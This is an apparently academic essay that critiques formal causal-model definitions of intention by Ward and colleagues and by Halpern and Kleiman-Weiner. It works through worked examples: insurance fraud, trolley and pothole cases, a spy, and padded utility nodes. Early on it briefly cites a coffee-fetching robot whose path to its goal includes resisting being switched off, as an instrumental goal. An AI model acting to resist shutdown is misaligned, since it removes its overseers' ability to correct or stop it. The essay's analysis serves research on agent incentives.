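Theorem 7 states that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome, in Halpern's sense, in the agent's own causal model. In the proof, if the alternative policy produced the same outcome in setting e, fixing that outcome in e would be unnecessary and e could be dropped from the group. Minimality over settings rules this out, so the outcome must differ under the alternative, which makes the decision a cause. Corollary 8 states that if an outcome in setting e is the same under every policy, the agent does not intentionally cause it with any policy. Ward and colleagues cite these results to exclude the sleeping user. However, the step of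 dropping e can fail when the test also fixes other variables.

Theorems 10 and 11 concern the causal diagram. By Theorem 10, every intended outcome lies on a chain of arrows from the decision to a utility node. In the example of a robot that fetches coffee, the chain passes through acquiring the beans, operating the machine, resisting attempts to switch the robot off, and delivering the coffee. Because resisting is on the chain, the diagram cannot rule out that the robot intends it. The diagram does rule out intending any effect that has no path to a utility node, such as the noise of the machine.

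Theorem 11 is a weaker converse. For any diagram with such a chain through a variable O, it states that there are equations and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of O in some setting. The proof constructs a model in which each variable on the chain passes its highest or lowest value to the next, so the agent's whole payoff depends on O. The theorem does not show that the agent intends O in every model with that diagram. For example, if nobody would ever try to switch the coffee robot off, resisting would not change the robot's payoff.

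The same chain of arrows is the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, which Everitt and others defined earlier. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive when its payoff would change if it could use its decision to control O separately from everything else the decision affects. Ward and colleagues conclude that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental goals. The theorems support this for diagrams, but the two notions can differ in a particular model, because an effect on the chain can lower the agent's payoff without the agent intending it.

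Their Proposition 9 connects Definition 6 to the older definition. It states that if an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, then it intentionally causes that variable's outcome in some setting. This is not true in general. Suppose a farmer can open a sluice at a cost of 5. Dry and wet years are equally likely, and he has to decide before he knows which this one will be. The water reaches his field, which is worth 100 to him in a dry year and −40 in a wet one, so it is worth 30 on average. The water also fills his duck pond, which is worth 20 in either year. Opening the sluice is therefore worth 30 + 20 − 5 = 45, and leaving it closed is worth 0.

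If we fix variables in every setting, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do, guaranteeing the water on the field gives the farmer 30, guaranteeing the full pond gives him 20, and guaranteeing both gives him 50. Only the pair is sufficient, so he intends to affect both. Under Definition 6, we can fix the water on the field only in the dry year, which is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and is sufficient without the pond. Every sufficient collection must include the water in the dry year, since everything else together is worth at most 20. That makes it the only minimal collection, so the farmer does not intentionally fill his pond in any setting. The proof of Proposition 9 does not account for the fact that narrowing the settings for one variable can make another variable unnecessary.

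### Rare settings

Minimality over settings can also exclude a result only because it was unlikely. Suppose the spy's minefield is in the east with probability 0.95 and in the west with probability 0.05. Success is still worth 1, signalling subtracts 0.1 and silence yields 0, so signalling is again worth 0.9. Suppose also that silence is the only alternative and that the test fixes only the submarines' course. Fixing their course when the mines are in the east makes silence worth 0.95, more than the 0.9 from signalling, so there is no need to fix it when the mines are in the west. Under this test, if the mines are in the west and the spy lures the submarines onto them, he does not intentionally cause them to go there.

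| Chance that the mines are in the west | Cost of signalling | Value of signalling | Silence, course fixed only in east setting | Silence, course fixed only in west setting | Courses intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Both |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | East only |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Both |

The result depends on which variables the test may fix. Definition 6 allows it to fix any variable, including the spy's payoff. If he has a single payoff node, fixing it in the east setting gives 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which is not enough. Also fixing the submarines' course in the west setting raises the total to 0.905, which is enough, so the westward course becomes intended again. This hardly seems a good reason for the change, since the spy's aims are the same either way.

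Ward and colleagues say they meet Ashton's requirement about unlikely results because an outcome with any non-zero probability can be intended. This holds for the assassin with a 1 per cent chance of hitting his target, because no other setting gives him a reason to shoot. But Ashton requires that unlikeliness not excuse the agent, which is stronger than allowing some unlikely outcomes to count as intended. In the second and third rows of the table, the spy has the same aim, accepts the same loss of utility and does the same thing when he sees that the mines are in the west. Only the probability of that setting differs, and in the third row it excuses him.

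A 5 per cent possibility does not count as intended when the alternative has a probability of 95 per cent, but it does when it is one of 20 equally likely possibilities. Suppose there were 20 possible minefields, each with probability 0.05. The slack of 0.1 would let a sufficient collection leave out any two of them, so each minefield would belong to some minimal collection of 18. The spy would therefore intend to lure the submarines to whichever minefield was the real one.

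The older rule, Definition 4.8, does not help if the variable is the submarines' course. East is the best single value, so the spy would count as intending to send them east even when he sends them west. The rule does better if the variable is whether the submarines hit the mines. Hitting them is the best value, so the rule counts a hit as intended whether it happens in the east or the west. Definition 6 still excludes the western hit, because guaranteeing only the eastern one is enough.

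A larger reference set solves the problem for this spy. He knows where the mines are before he signals, so the set can include the policy of signalling only when they are in the east. That policy is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855. If the submarines were guaranteed to go west when the mines were there, it would be worth 0.905, more than the 0.9 he gets from always signalling. Relative to this policy, he intends to lure them west. The two policies differ only when the mines are in the west, so the comparison weighs the benefit in that setting against the expected utility he loses by signalling there, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, rather than the whole 0.1. The honest policy in the war game isolates the weak setting in the same way.

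This solution works only if the modeller includes the right policy and the agent can act differently in the rare setting. Suppose the spy must decide whether to plant a transmitter before he learns where the mines are. Planting it lowers his utility by 0.1, and it will send the submarines to whichever side is correct. He has no other decision to make, so the western course again counts as unintended.

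One could instead drop minimality over settings and keep every setting in which fixing the outcome makes the alternative better for the agent. The definition would then handle the transmitter case correctly and still exclude the sleeping user, since fixing that outcome changes nothing. But minimality would still apply to variables. If the model had one variable for whether the submarines hit the eastern mines and another for whether they hit the western ones, the first would be sufficient alone and the western hit would be excluded. What the spy counts as intending would then depend on whether the modeller used one variable or two for the hits.

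## Merging, copying and inserting outcome variables

The spy's intentions can depend on how many variables the modeller uses for the hits. The minimality clause compares sets of variables, so if one variable records two events, no subset contains one event without the other. A modeller can therefore sometimes change which outcomes count as intended just by redescribing them, without changing the agent's options, beliefs or payoffs.

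### Idle variables and copies

Adding a variable that has no influence on the payoff, such as the smoke from Bob's fire, makes no difference, because no minimal set contains it. The same is true of a variable that copies an intended effect. In the model without chance, suppose Bob's bank prints a statement that shows any payment from the insurer, so that B = I, while his payoff is still 10 × I − D. If we fix B = 1 while he stays at home, he gets a false statement and no money, so his payoff is 0. Fixing the payout and the statement together gives him 10, but so does fixing the payout alone, so the set containing both is not minimal. The loss of Alice's car is also a copy, since C and I both equal D. By Ward and colleagues' theorem on paths, Bob cannot intend the car's loss or the statement, because neither has a path to a utility node.

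A copy does count as intended if the payoff depends on it. If Bob cares only about the figure on his statement, his payoff is 10 × B − D. Guaranteeing either the payout or the figure then makes staying at home worth 10, so he intends both. Lighting the fire is worth 9 and staying at home 0 under either formula, so we cannot tell from his choice which formula is right.

### The payout and the car as one variable

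We can replace I and C with a single variable M, which is 1 if the insurer pays and the car burns, and 0 if neither happens. The equation is M = D and the payoff is 10 × M − D. If Bob stays at home and we fix M = 1, he gets 10, which is more than the 9 he gets from lighting the fire. The only smaller set is the empty set, and if he stays at home and we fix nothing, he gets 0. So {M} is minimal, and Bob intends an outcome that includes the loss of Alice's car.

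This happens even if Bob would much prefer the car to survive:

| Value of the car's loss to Bob | Fire | Home, payout guaranteed | Home, car's loss guaranteed | Home, merged variable fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| −3 | 6 | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| −8 | 1 | 10 | −8 | 2 |

In every row, Bob intends only the payout when the variables are separate, but he intends the payout and the loss of the car together when they are merged, because staying at home gives him the same combination without the cost of the fire. Minimal sets normally exclude disliked effects, but here we cannot remove the loss of the car without also removing the payout.

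Merging all the outcome variables into one makes the definition useless. If a single variable records everything that follows from an action, guaranteeing its value gives the agent all the consequences without the disutility of acting. The agent then intends every consequence of any action that was better than doing nothing.

Chance makes the problem less severe. Suppose again that the insurer pays with probability 0.8 and the wind carries the flames to the car with probability 0.5. The merged variable now needs four values, one for each combination of payout or no payout and car burnt or intact. Under Definition 4.8, Bob counts as intending the best of these values. If he dislikes losing the car, that is a payout with the car intact. But if he is indifferent to the car, a payout with the car burnt is equally good, and he counts as intending that outcome too.

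Under Ward and colleagues' Definition 6, we can fix the merged variable M in some settings and not in others. If Bob is indifferent to the car, lighting the fire is worth 7. Staying at home is worth 8 if we fix M in both settings where the insurer pays, but 4 if we fix it in only one. So Bob does not intend to burn the car when the insurer refuses to pay, but he does when the insurer pays and the wind blows towards the car. Minimality over settings can separate two events only in settings where they do not both occur.

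### Hitting the man and killing him

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a merger of this kind in the loop case, where diverting the trolley saves five people because the trolley hits a man on the side track. Their main model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops in time. They also consider a model that leaves out the collision variable, in which the trolley stops if and only if the man dies. Diverting the trolley is worth 4 in both models, since the rescue is worth 5 and the death −1.

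| Model | Equations | Lever left alone, death guaranteed | Death intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision and death separate | dies = hit, stops = hit | −1 | No |
| Collision and death merged | dies = diverted, stops = dies | 5 − 1 = 4 | Yes |

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept both results. They think the merged model is appropriate if the agent "cannot even imagine" hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention, like causation and blameworthiness, is "very much model dependent".

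Even with separate variables, the death can count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a case where the man on the side track plans to blow up ten other people. If his death is worth 9 on balance, diverting the trolley is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Leaving the lever is worth only 5 if the rescue alone is guaranteed, and only 9 if the death alone is guaranteed. Both must be guaranteed for leaving the lever to be as good as diverting, so the agent intends both.

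The merged model also makes a questionable prediction if the man on the loop dies of a heart attack while the trolley stays on the main track. The equation "stops = dies" implies that the trolley stops, but in fact it would hit the five. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) says that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. If the variable means only that the man dies, the correct equations make his death and the stopping of the trolley each depend directly on the lever. Guaranteeing his death then gives −1, and the agent does not intend his death. The opposite verdict requires the variable to mean that the trolley kills him, which combines a useful event with a harmful one, as Bob's merged variable does.

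### Where to insert a variable

In Sander Beckers's example, the student counts as intending to get a job only once the value of her grades is assigned to a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this variable to the separate variable for death in the loop case, since both separate a means from something that follows from it. But the death variable removes the death from what the agent intends, while the accomplishment variable adds the job.

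Only some insertions have this effect. Suppose we instead add a job interview, which the student gets because of her grades and which leads to the job. If the interview is guaranteed, she can get the job without the grades. That outcome is worth 10, less than the 19 she gets from studying, so the grades are still the only minimal set.

| Variable added | Payoff | Job intended? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × grades + 10 × job − study | No |
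| Interview, between grades and job | 10 × grades + 10 × job − study | No |
| Accomplishment, with no value of its own | 10 × grades + 10 × job − study | No |
| Accomplishment, with the value of the grades | 10 × accomplishment + 10 × job − study | Yes |

The accomplishment variable works because it lets us guarantee what the student values about her grades without guaranteeing the job. In a SCIM, a separate utility node for the grades can do the same.

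Inserting a variable that only passes on influence already in the model can add intended effects but cannot remove any. Substituting the new variable's equation into the others gives back the old model, so fixing any set of old variables has the same result as before. A set that was minimal in the old model is still minimal, because it and all its subsets contain only old variables. Insertion therefore carries less risk than merging of missing an intention, but more risk of finding too many. With suitable equations, inserting a variable can even add an intended effect that the agent dislikes.

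### The potholers and the problem of closeness

Philosophers found a similar difficulty while debating the doctrine of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the doctrine sometimes permits causing a harm as a side effect of bringing about a good result, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that result. Applying the doctrine requires deciding whether a harm was a means or only a side effect.

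Philippa Foot, in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a party of potholers trapped in a cave by a fat man stuck in its mouth. Floodwater is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they intend only to blast him out of the opening, and merely foresee his death. Foot says the example shows how ridiculous one version of the doctrine would be (quoted in Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, *Quinn on Double Effect*). She makes the same point about an operation in which a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull. Even if the crushing and the death are two events, she thinks they are "much too close" for the doctrine to apply. *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz 2023), a Polish review of the current debate, credits Foot with posing this problem, now known as the problem of closeness.

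The potholers' excuse works under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition if the model has separate variables for the blast and the death. Suppose the blast both kills the man and clears the opening, saving the party is worth 5, and the man's death is worth −1. If they don't use the dynamite but his death is guaranteed, his body still blocks the way out, and the outcome is worth −1. They therefore intend the blast but not the death. If one variable records both, they intend both. The loop case gives the same results.

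Bennett's terror bomber, who needs the civilians only to seem dead, is another version of the problem. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney describes a worry, shared by Bennett and other philosophers, that a harm that looks intended is really only foreseen, and that the bomber intends a neutral effect closely connected to it. The bomber intends the deaths if they demoralise the enemy. But a modeller could say that the bombing leaves the civilians motionless, that this demoralises the enemy, and that their deaths are a further effect. Guaranteeing only the deaths then gives the bomber 0, less than the 9 he gets from bombing, so in this model he does not intend them.

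One reply is to treat an effect as intended if it is close enough to something intended. In a model, this amounts to merging the two variables. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) raises a possible problem with the example of a person who can stop a lethal attacker only by shooting him at close range with a flame-thrower. Quite plausibly, the defender intends only to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresees his death. But if we say that the terror bomber intends to kill the civilians as a means of making them appear dead, we may also have to say that the defender intends to kill the attacker as a means of incapacitating him.

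*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) changes the moral principle instead. Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone and this will harm that person, whether or not the agent intends the harm, because the agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes the remark that, in some of the cases the doctrine seems to condemn, the agent intends neither the harm nor anything causally very close to it.

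Quinn's principle applies to the loop case and the cave without a merged variable, because the agent intends the collision or the blast, which affects the man and leads to his death. When the payout and the car are separate variables, the principle doesn't count against Bob over the car, because the payout doesn't affect Alice. If the two are merged, Bob intends something that does affect her, and the principle applies to him. Quinn therefore doesn't need to decide whether a harm is part of the means, but must still keep the means separate from unrelated side effects. The principle is also about which choices are hard to justify, so a court or a modeller can't use it to determine whether the potholers intended the man's death.

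Delaney instead examines how far the commonsense concept of intention can support a consistent use of the doctrine. Markoč rejects the doctrine and discusses closeness as one of the objections to it. Neither approach helps much in writing a formal definition, because the definition is meant to replace case-by-case judgment and must classify the death even if the doctrine is false.

### Rules for choosing variables

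One could keep the formal definitions but restrict the variables to which they apply. The philosopher James Woodward's condition of independent fixability requires that we could set each variable to any of its values, regardless of the values we give the others. Halpern and Hitchcock offer broader advice on modelling, including that the variables should be able to represent the relevant possibilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about the loop suggests a third rule, that separate variables should represent what the agent can imagine separately.

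| Rule | Copy of the payout | Payout and car merged | Collision and death merged | Accomplishment inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fixability | Blocked if it only renames the payout | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Representing the relevant possibilities | Allowed if it is a separate event | Blocked with two values, allowed with four | Blocked with two values, allowed with four | Allowed |
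| What the agent can imagine separately | Allowed if Bob can imagine it separately | Blocked | Blocked, unless the agent cannot imagine a survivor | Allowed if she can imagine it separately |

Halpern and Hitchcock defend a condition like Woodward's with the example of Martha, who says "hello" loudly. If one variable records whether she says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, setting the first to no and the second to yes is meaningless. This matters for intention because the guarantee test relies on combinations that the agent cannot produce. The condition also helps with Ashton's worry about an insurance payout without the insured event. Fixing I = 1 without a fire is a contradiction if I means that the insurer compensates Bob for a fire, but not if it means only that he receives the money.

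The same condition blocks the model in which the bomber intends the civilians to be motionless but not dead, because the test would require them to be dead and moving. It does not block either merger, since replacing two variables with one leaves fewer variables that could conflict. It also excludes some useful models. The driver with the light car wants someone to push it and does not mind who. We could add a variable for whether someone comes. If someone were guaranteed to come, silence would be worth 10 and shouting 9, so he would intend that someone come. But if only Nora and Felix could help, we cannot set this variable to yes while setting both of theirs to no. Independent fixability therefore excludes the most natural description of what he intends, unless we remove the variables for Nora and Felix.

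Halpern and Hitchcock go further by objecting to a model in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and a single variable records whose rock hits it. They point out that both rocks could hit, or neither, and that this variable does not let us intervene on each hit separately. Bob's two-valued variable M similarly cannot represent a clerk paying him by mistake while the car is safe. Giving M four values solves that problem, but fixing M at its actual value still guarantees the loss of the car along with the payout. To block the four-valued version, we would need a rule that any two effects we could set separately must have separate variables.

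Such a rule would have no natural stopping point. Suppose the insurer sends Bob two cheques, one worth 9.5 to him for the garage and one worth 0.5 for the tools inside. If only the larger cheque is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 9.5, more than the 9 from lighting the fire, so he does not count as intending to receive the smaller one. A single variable for a payout worth 10 is reasonable and avoids this result, but the rule would forbid it. Halpern and Hitchcock require less detail. They say that a variable for how hard someone pushes a stuck door needs two values if only the door matters, but three if a gentler push would also set off an alarm.

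They also suggest checking whether a verdict settles as the modeller adds variables. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept a model that has reached the settled verdict. If it keeps alternating, a lawyer could object to any one model in the sequence. Insertions like the student's accomplishment can change the verdict on an effect only once, from unintended to intended, so it always settles. This favours the longer model, in which she intends to get the job. Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that adding variables changes what causes what only if it changes the pattern of paths in the model. This does not carry over to intention. In a SCIM with a single payoff node, the accomplishment only adds a step to the existing path from grades to payoff, yet it changes whether the student intends to get the job.

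The imagination rule benefits from using the agent's own view of the situation. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) similarly argues that we can understand someone's intention in turning on a stove only if we refer to the same causal model, in which the stove heats the water. Bob can easily imagine being paid without the car burning, so the rule blocks that merger however many values the variable has. But the rule makes intention depend on how imaginative the agent is. Two people could divert the trolley with the same payoffs and the same certainty that the man will die, and only the one who could not imagine him surviving would intend to kill him. If the agent has never thought that people sometimes survive such collisions, the rule also excludes more detailed models built by an expert who knows that they do.

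The rule also fails to deal with the potholers, who can presumably imagine the man surviving the explosion by a miracle. It could be tightened to require separate variables only if the agent thinks the action might produce one effect without the other. The potholers are sure that the blast will kill the man, so the two events would have to be merged into one variable, and the potholers would intend his death. But in the version without chance, Bob is equally sure that the fire will bring both the payout and the loss of the car. Those would have to be merged too, and he would intend to burn the car. Any side effect that the agent was certain would accompany the intended result would then count as directly intended, which the distinction between direct and oblique intent was meant to prevent.

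## Padded and divided utility nodes

In Beckers's example, the student counts as intending to get a job once the value of her grades has its own variable. This changes how the model represents her payoff, but not her choice or its effects. Such changes are easy to make in a SCIM because a modeller can rewrite the utility nodes without changing any outcome.

A padded utility node is one that a modeller adds or reshapes without changing the total payoff in any outcome the agent can reach. The examples below, which pad Bob's payoff, do not come from the papers. They start from the model without chance, in which I = D, C = D and the payoff is 10 × I − D, so lighting the fire is worth 9 and staying at home is worth 0.

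### Why influence diagrams have several utility nodes

SCIMs inherit their utility nodes from influence diagrams. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) sets out the usual convention that no arrows leave these nodes and that the total utility is their sum. *Incremental computation of the value of perfect information in stepwise-decomposable influence diagrams* (2013) describes each node as representing "one portion of the decision maker's utilities", but the convention does not determine what the portions should be.

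One reason to divide utility is to simplify computation. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) points out that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so a program can handle each part separately and does not need the probability of every complete outcome. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) calls it reasonable to assume that utility is a sum or product of parts. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) notes that users of influence diagrams often assume a sum "for convenience".

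Dividing utility among several nodes does not affect which policy is best, because that depends only on total utility. But it can affect what the agent intends under Ward and colleagues' Definition 6, which allows us to fix any variable, including a utility node.

### Constant nodes and the total payoff

Adding a utility node that is always 7 makes lighting the fire worth 16 and staying at home worth 7. Fixing the new node at 7 changes nothing, so no minimal set contains it. We could also draw an arrow from C to this node, even though the node's value never changes. The car would then lie on a path from the decision to a utility node, so the graphical criterion would no longer exclude it. But staying at home with the car's loss guaranteed would still be worth only 7, so Bob would still not intend that loss.

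By contrast, a single utility node for an agent's total payoff always passes the guarantee test, as the warehouse robot example showed. If Bob's only utility node is U = 10 × I − D, then unless he was indifferent to begin with, {U} is minimal, so he intends his own payoff.

Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to seem good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons would have been enough by itself. She intends all three effects, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter. With a single utility node, she would also intend her own utility, and so would someone who gave only to help others. Read as a claim about motives, this would make everyone an egoist. But in standard expected utility theory, utility is just a number that represents an agent's preferences, so saying that Alice intends it means only that she acted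 on her preferences.

At least when no chance is involved, {U} is sufficient alone, so no minimal set can contain U together with another variable. Allowing U to be fixed is therefore also harmless in that it adds U to what Bob intends and changes nothing else. This no longer holds if we fix the payoff only in some settings, as the spy's case showed, or spread it over several nodes.

### Two nodes that cancel

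Suppose Bob does not care about Alice's car, but we write his payoff as the sum of two nodes:

- U1 = 10 × I − D − 5 × C
- U2 = 5 × C

The two terms for the car cancel, so the total is still 10 × I − D. If Bob lights the fire, U1 is 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 and U2 is 5.

| Fixed while Bob stays at home | U1 | U2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| U1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| U1 and C | 4 | 5 | 9 |

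Lighting the fire is worth 9, so {U1, C} is sufficient, and no proper subset of it is. Under Definition 6, Bob therefore intends to burn the car. Fixing U1 at 4 keeps the deduction of 5 for a burnt car even in a world where the car is intact. Fixing C then adds the 5 from U2 with no further deduction.

Any positive number would work in place of 5, because U1 alone would still be that much less than 9. The method even works for an effect Bob dislikes. If the loss of the car is worth −3 to him, lighting the fire is worth 6. With U1 = 10 × I − D − 8 × C and U2 = 5 × C, staying at home is then worth 1 if we fix U1, −3 if we fix C, and 6 if we fix both. We could add the smoke and the noise of the fire engines to the two nodes in the same way, and Bob would intend those as well.

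The one limit is that cancelling nodes cannot make Bob intend something he did not influence. If it would have rained whatever Bob did, we could subtract 5 for rain in one node and add it back in the other, but fixing the first node would be enough because the second would already include the 5 for rain.

Requiring the alternative to be strictly better would block the pair in the table, which relies on a tie at 9. But this requirement would not help if the cost of the fire had its own node. If U1 = 10 × I − 5 × C and a separate node represents −D, fixing U1 and C makes staying at home worth 5 + 5 = 10.

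The problem also arises when the nodes are not added together. *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities* (2016) studies a more general class of diagrams, in which the sum is a special case. Suppose Bob's payoff is the product of two nodes. The first is 10 if he lights the fire and 1 if he stays at home, halved if the car burns. The second is 2 if the car burns and 1 otherwise. Lighting the fire is then worth 5 × 2 = 10. Staying at home is worth 5 if we fix the first node, 0.5 × 2 = 1 if we fix the car's loss, and 10 if we fix both.

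The graphical criterion does not detect the cancelling pair. In the original diagram, no arrow leaves C, which is enough to show that Bob does not intend the loss of the car. The new diagram has arrows from C to U1 and U2. Both arrows are correct because each node depends on C, but the diagram does not show that the two influences cancel.

Intention and the instrumental control incentive have the same graphical criterion, but they differ in this model. Under Definition 6, Bob intentionally burns the car. He has no incentive to control whether it burns, because the total utility is still 9 if he lights the fire and the car survives (U1 is 9 and U2 is 0).

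### Fixing only chance variables

The obvious repair is to let the test fix only chance variables. Every utility node then follows its own equation, so only the sum of the nodes matters. In Bob's case, −5 × C and 5 × C cancel no matter what values we give the other variables, so he again intends only the payout. The restriction also means that an agent no longer intends the total payoff.

Allowing only chance variables to be fixed makes the student's case harder to model. Without that restriction, if her grades and her job have separate utility nodes, each worth 10, we can fix the grades node at 10 and guarantee the job. Not studying is then worth 20, more than the 19 she gets from studying. Neither change alone would make not studying the better option, so she intends to get the job. Under the restriction, we can't fix the grades node, so the modeller has to add her sense of accomplishment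 as a chance variable.

The same workaround can restore the cancelling pair. *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams* (2012) proves a result about computation with a construction that replaces each value node with a chance variable and connects these variables, through a chain of further ones, to a single value node. Every strategy keeps the same expected utility. A simpler version for Bob makes U1 and U2 chance variables and adds one utility node for their sum. Fixing U1 and C is then allowed again, and Bob again intends to burn the car.

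Woodward's independent fixability condition rules this out if U1 is only a name for 10 × I − D − 5 × C, because we cannot set U1 to 4 while I, D and C are all 0. But U1 could be a real quantity, such as a bank balance, in which case the condition does not rule this out. The restriction to chance variables therefore needs a further rule about what can count as a chance variable.

### Payoffs that agree on every reachable outcome

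Some padding works even if we accept the restriction and use only real events. We can replace C with two signs that the car is burning. C1 is 1 if smoke fills the car, and C2 is 1 if the car's alarm sounds. The heat from the garage causes both directly, so C1 = D and C2 = D. We then add a utility node equal to 20 × C1 − 20 × C2.

This node is 0 whether Bob lights the fire or stays at home, so nobody who watched him choose between the two could distinguish it from a constant. But if he stays at home and we guarantee only the smoke, the node is 20. That is more than 9, so {C1} is minimal and Bob intends to fill Alice's car with smoke. Any number from 9 upwards gives the same result. With a smaller number, the smoke alone is not sufficient, and any sufficient set must contain the payout, which is sufficient without the smoke.

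The result depends on the causal order. If the smoke sets off the alarm, so that C2 = C1, guaranteeing the smoke also makes the alarm sound. The node's value stays at 20 − 20 = 0, and Bob does not intend the smoke. But if we swap the values, so that the alarm is worth 20 and the smoke −20, guaranteeing the alarm does not produce the smoke. Staying at home is then worth 20, and Bob intends the alarm. The trick therefore fails only when guaranteeing the welcome sign also brings about the unwelcome one.

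The cancelling pair left Bob's total payoff unchanged for every combination of values. The smoke and the alarm leave it unchanged only for combinations he can reach, and the guarantee test relies on the ones he cannot. Even with just the payout and the car, Bob cannot reach the three combinations in which he stays at home and one or both effects occur. We can assign these combinations any payoffs without changing the 9 he gets from lighting the fire or the 0 he gets from staying at home with neither effect.

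| Home, payout only | Home, car burnt only | Home, both | What Bob intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | The payout |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | The loss of the car |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Both, as a pair |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Each, but not the pair |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

In all five rows the agent lights the fire, and each option's payoff is the same from row to row. Together the rows cover every possible verdict on the two effects. The last row comes from the formula 10 × I × D − D, which makes the insurance money worthless to Bob unless there was a fire, as in the variant of Ashton's plane case.

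The tests are not arbitrary, because someone could really be delighted by smoke in Alice's car and equally annoyed by her alarm, and it would be fair to say that he intended the smoke. But Bob's choice between lighting the fire and staying at home does not show whether he is such a person. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour, face a similar problem. Following Arora and Doshi, Vassend notes that many reward functions fit any finite set of observed behaviour.

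### One payment or two

A modeller can change the verdict by padding, which adds values that cancel, or by dividing a benefit that Bob really receives. Suppose losing the car pleases Bob slightly, adding 0.8, so that lighting the fire is worth 10 + 0.8 − 1 = 9.8. If the payout were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 10, so he does not intend to burn the car. Now suppose the insurer pays in two parts, worth 9.5 and 0.5.

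| Guaranteed while Bob stays at home | Value of staying at home | At least 9.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger payment | 9.5 | No |
| Loss of the car | 0.8 | No |
| Larger payment and loss of the car | 10.3 | Yes |
| Both payments | 10 | Yes |

The set containing the larger payment and the loss of the car is now minimal, so Bob intends to burn the car, even though he still receives 10 from the insurer and likes the loss of the car as much as before. The slack rule lets a sufficient set leave out benefits worth up to 1. It can leave out the loss of the car alone, but not both that loss and the smaller payment, which together are worth 1.3.

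Dividing a payout into smaller instalments can make smaller effects count as intended. Suppose no instalment is worth more than a given effect, and the whole payout is worth more than the slack. We can leave out instalments one at a time until leaving out another would exceed the slack. The remaining slack is then less than one instalment, so leaving out the effect as well would exceed it. The effect therefore belongs to a minimal set. If the insurer paid in 1,000 instalments worth 0.01 each, Bob would intend any welcome effect worth at least 0.01 to him. Dividing a benefit never stops the agent from intending a different effect, because any group of benefits that a set could leave out before can still be left out.

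The new verdict can be defended, but the defense depends on how the insurer divides the payment. If Bob were certain to receive the larger payment whether or not he lit the fire, he would still light it for the smaller payment and the loss of the car, which are together worth 1.3, against the fire's disutility of 1. The loss of the car would then help decide whether he lights the fire. With a single payment, there is no corresponding situation. It is hard to see why the insurer's billing system should determine whether Bob intended to burn Alice's car. This dependence also casts doubt on the clause's exclusion of small benefits, since the exclusion works only when the larger benefits come in big enough pieces.

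Under Definition 6, the example works even if the insurer makes only one payment. We can represent the payout with a single variable, I, and split its utility between two nodes, 9.5 × I and 0.5 × I, with another node for the car. Fixing the first node and the loss of the car makes staying at home worth 10.3, and fixing only one of them is not enough. The restriction to chance variables blocks this version, because guaranteeing I guarantees both payout nodes, but it does not block the version with two real payments.

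### Utility assigned to whole worlds

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign utility to whole worlds, so their definition has no utility nodes to fix. Bob therefore does not intend his total payoff, and nobody can divide the payout's value without dividing the payout. The cancelling pair also disappears, because U1 + U2 and 10 × I − D are the same function on worlds.

The smoke and the alarm are still a problem, because the utility function must assign a value to a world with smoke but no alarm, even if Bob can never produce that world. All five rows of the earlier table are also possible utility functions on worlds, as are the two payments if each has a variable. A modeller can always add a variable that carries part of the payoff, as with the student's sense of accomplishment.

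Assigning utility to worlds also makes it harder to measure the cost of an action, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use to define degree of blameworthiness. They select "action-cost variables", such as effort or danger, and measure how much utility changes when only these variables take the values the action would give them. They acknowledge that the selection depends partly on the modeller. Their framework avoids dividing utility among nodes, but measuring blameworthiness still requires separating the action-cost variables from the others.

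### Candidate repairs

Besides fixing only chance variables, one could require a single utility node, use a standard rule for dividing the payoff, or rely on the agent's behaviour when effects are guaranteed.

| Repair | Cancelling nodes | One payout, two nodes | Smoke and alarm | Two real payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only chance variables | Blocked, unless relabelled | Blocked, unless relabelled | Open | Open |
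| Single utility node | Blocked, unless relabelled | Blocked, unless relabelled | Open | Open |
| Vassend's value nodes | Blocked, if separate values come from the total | Blocked | Open | Open |
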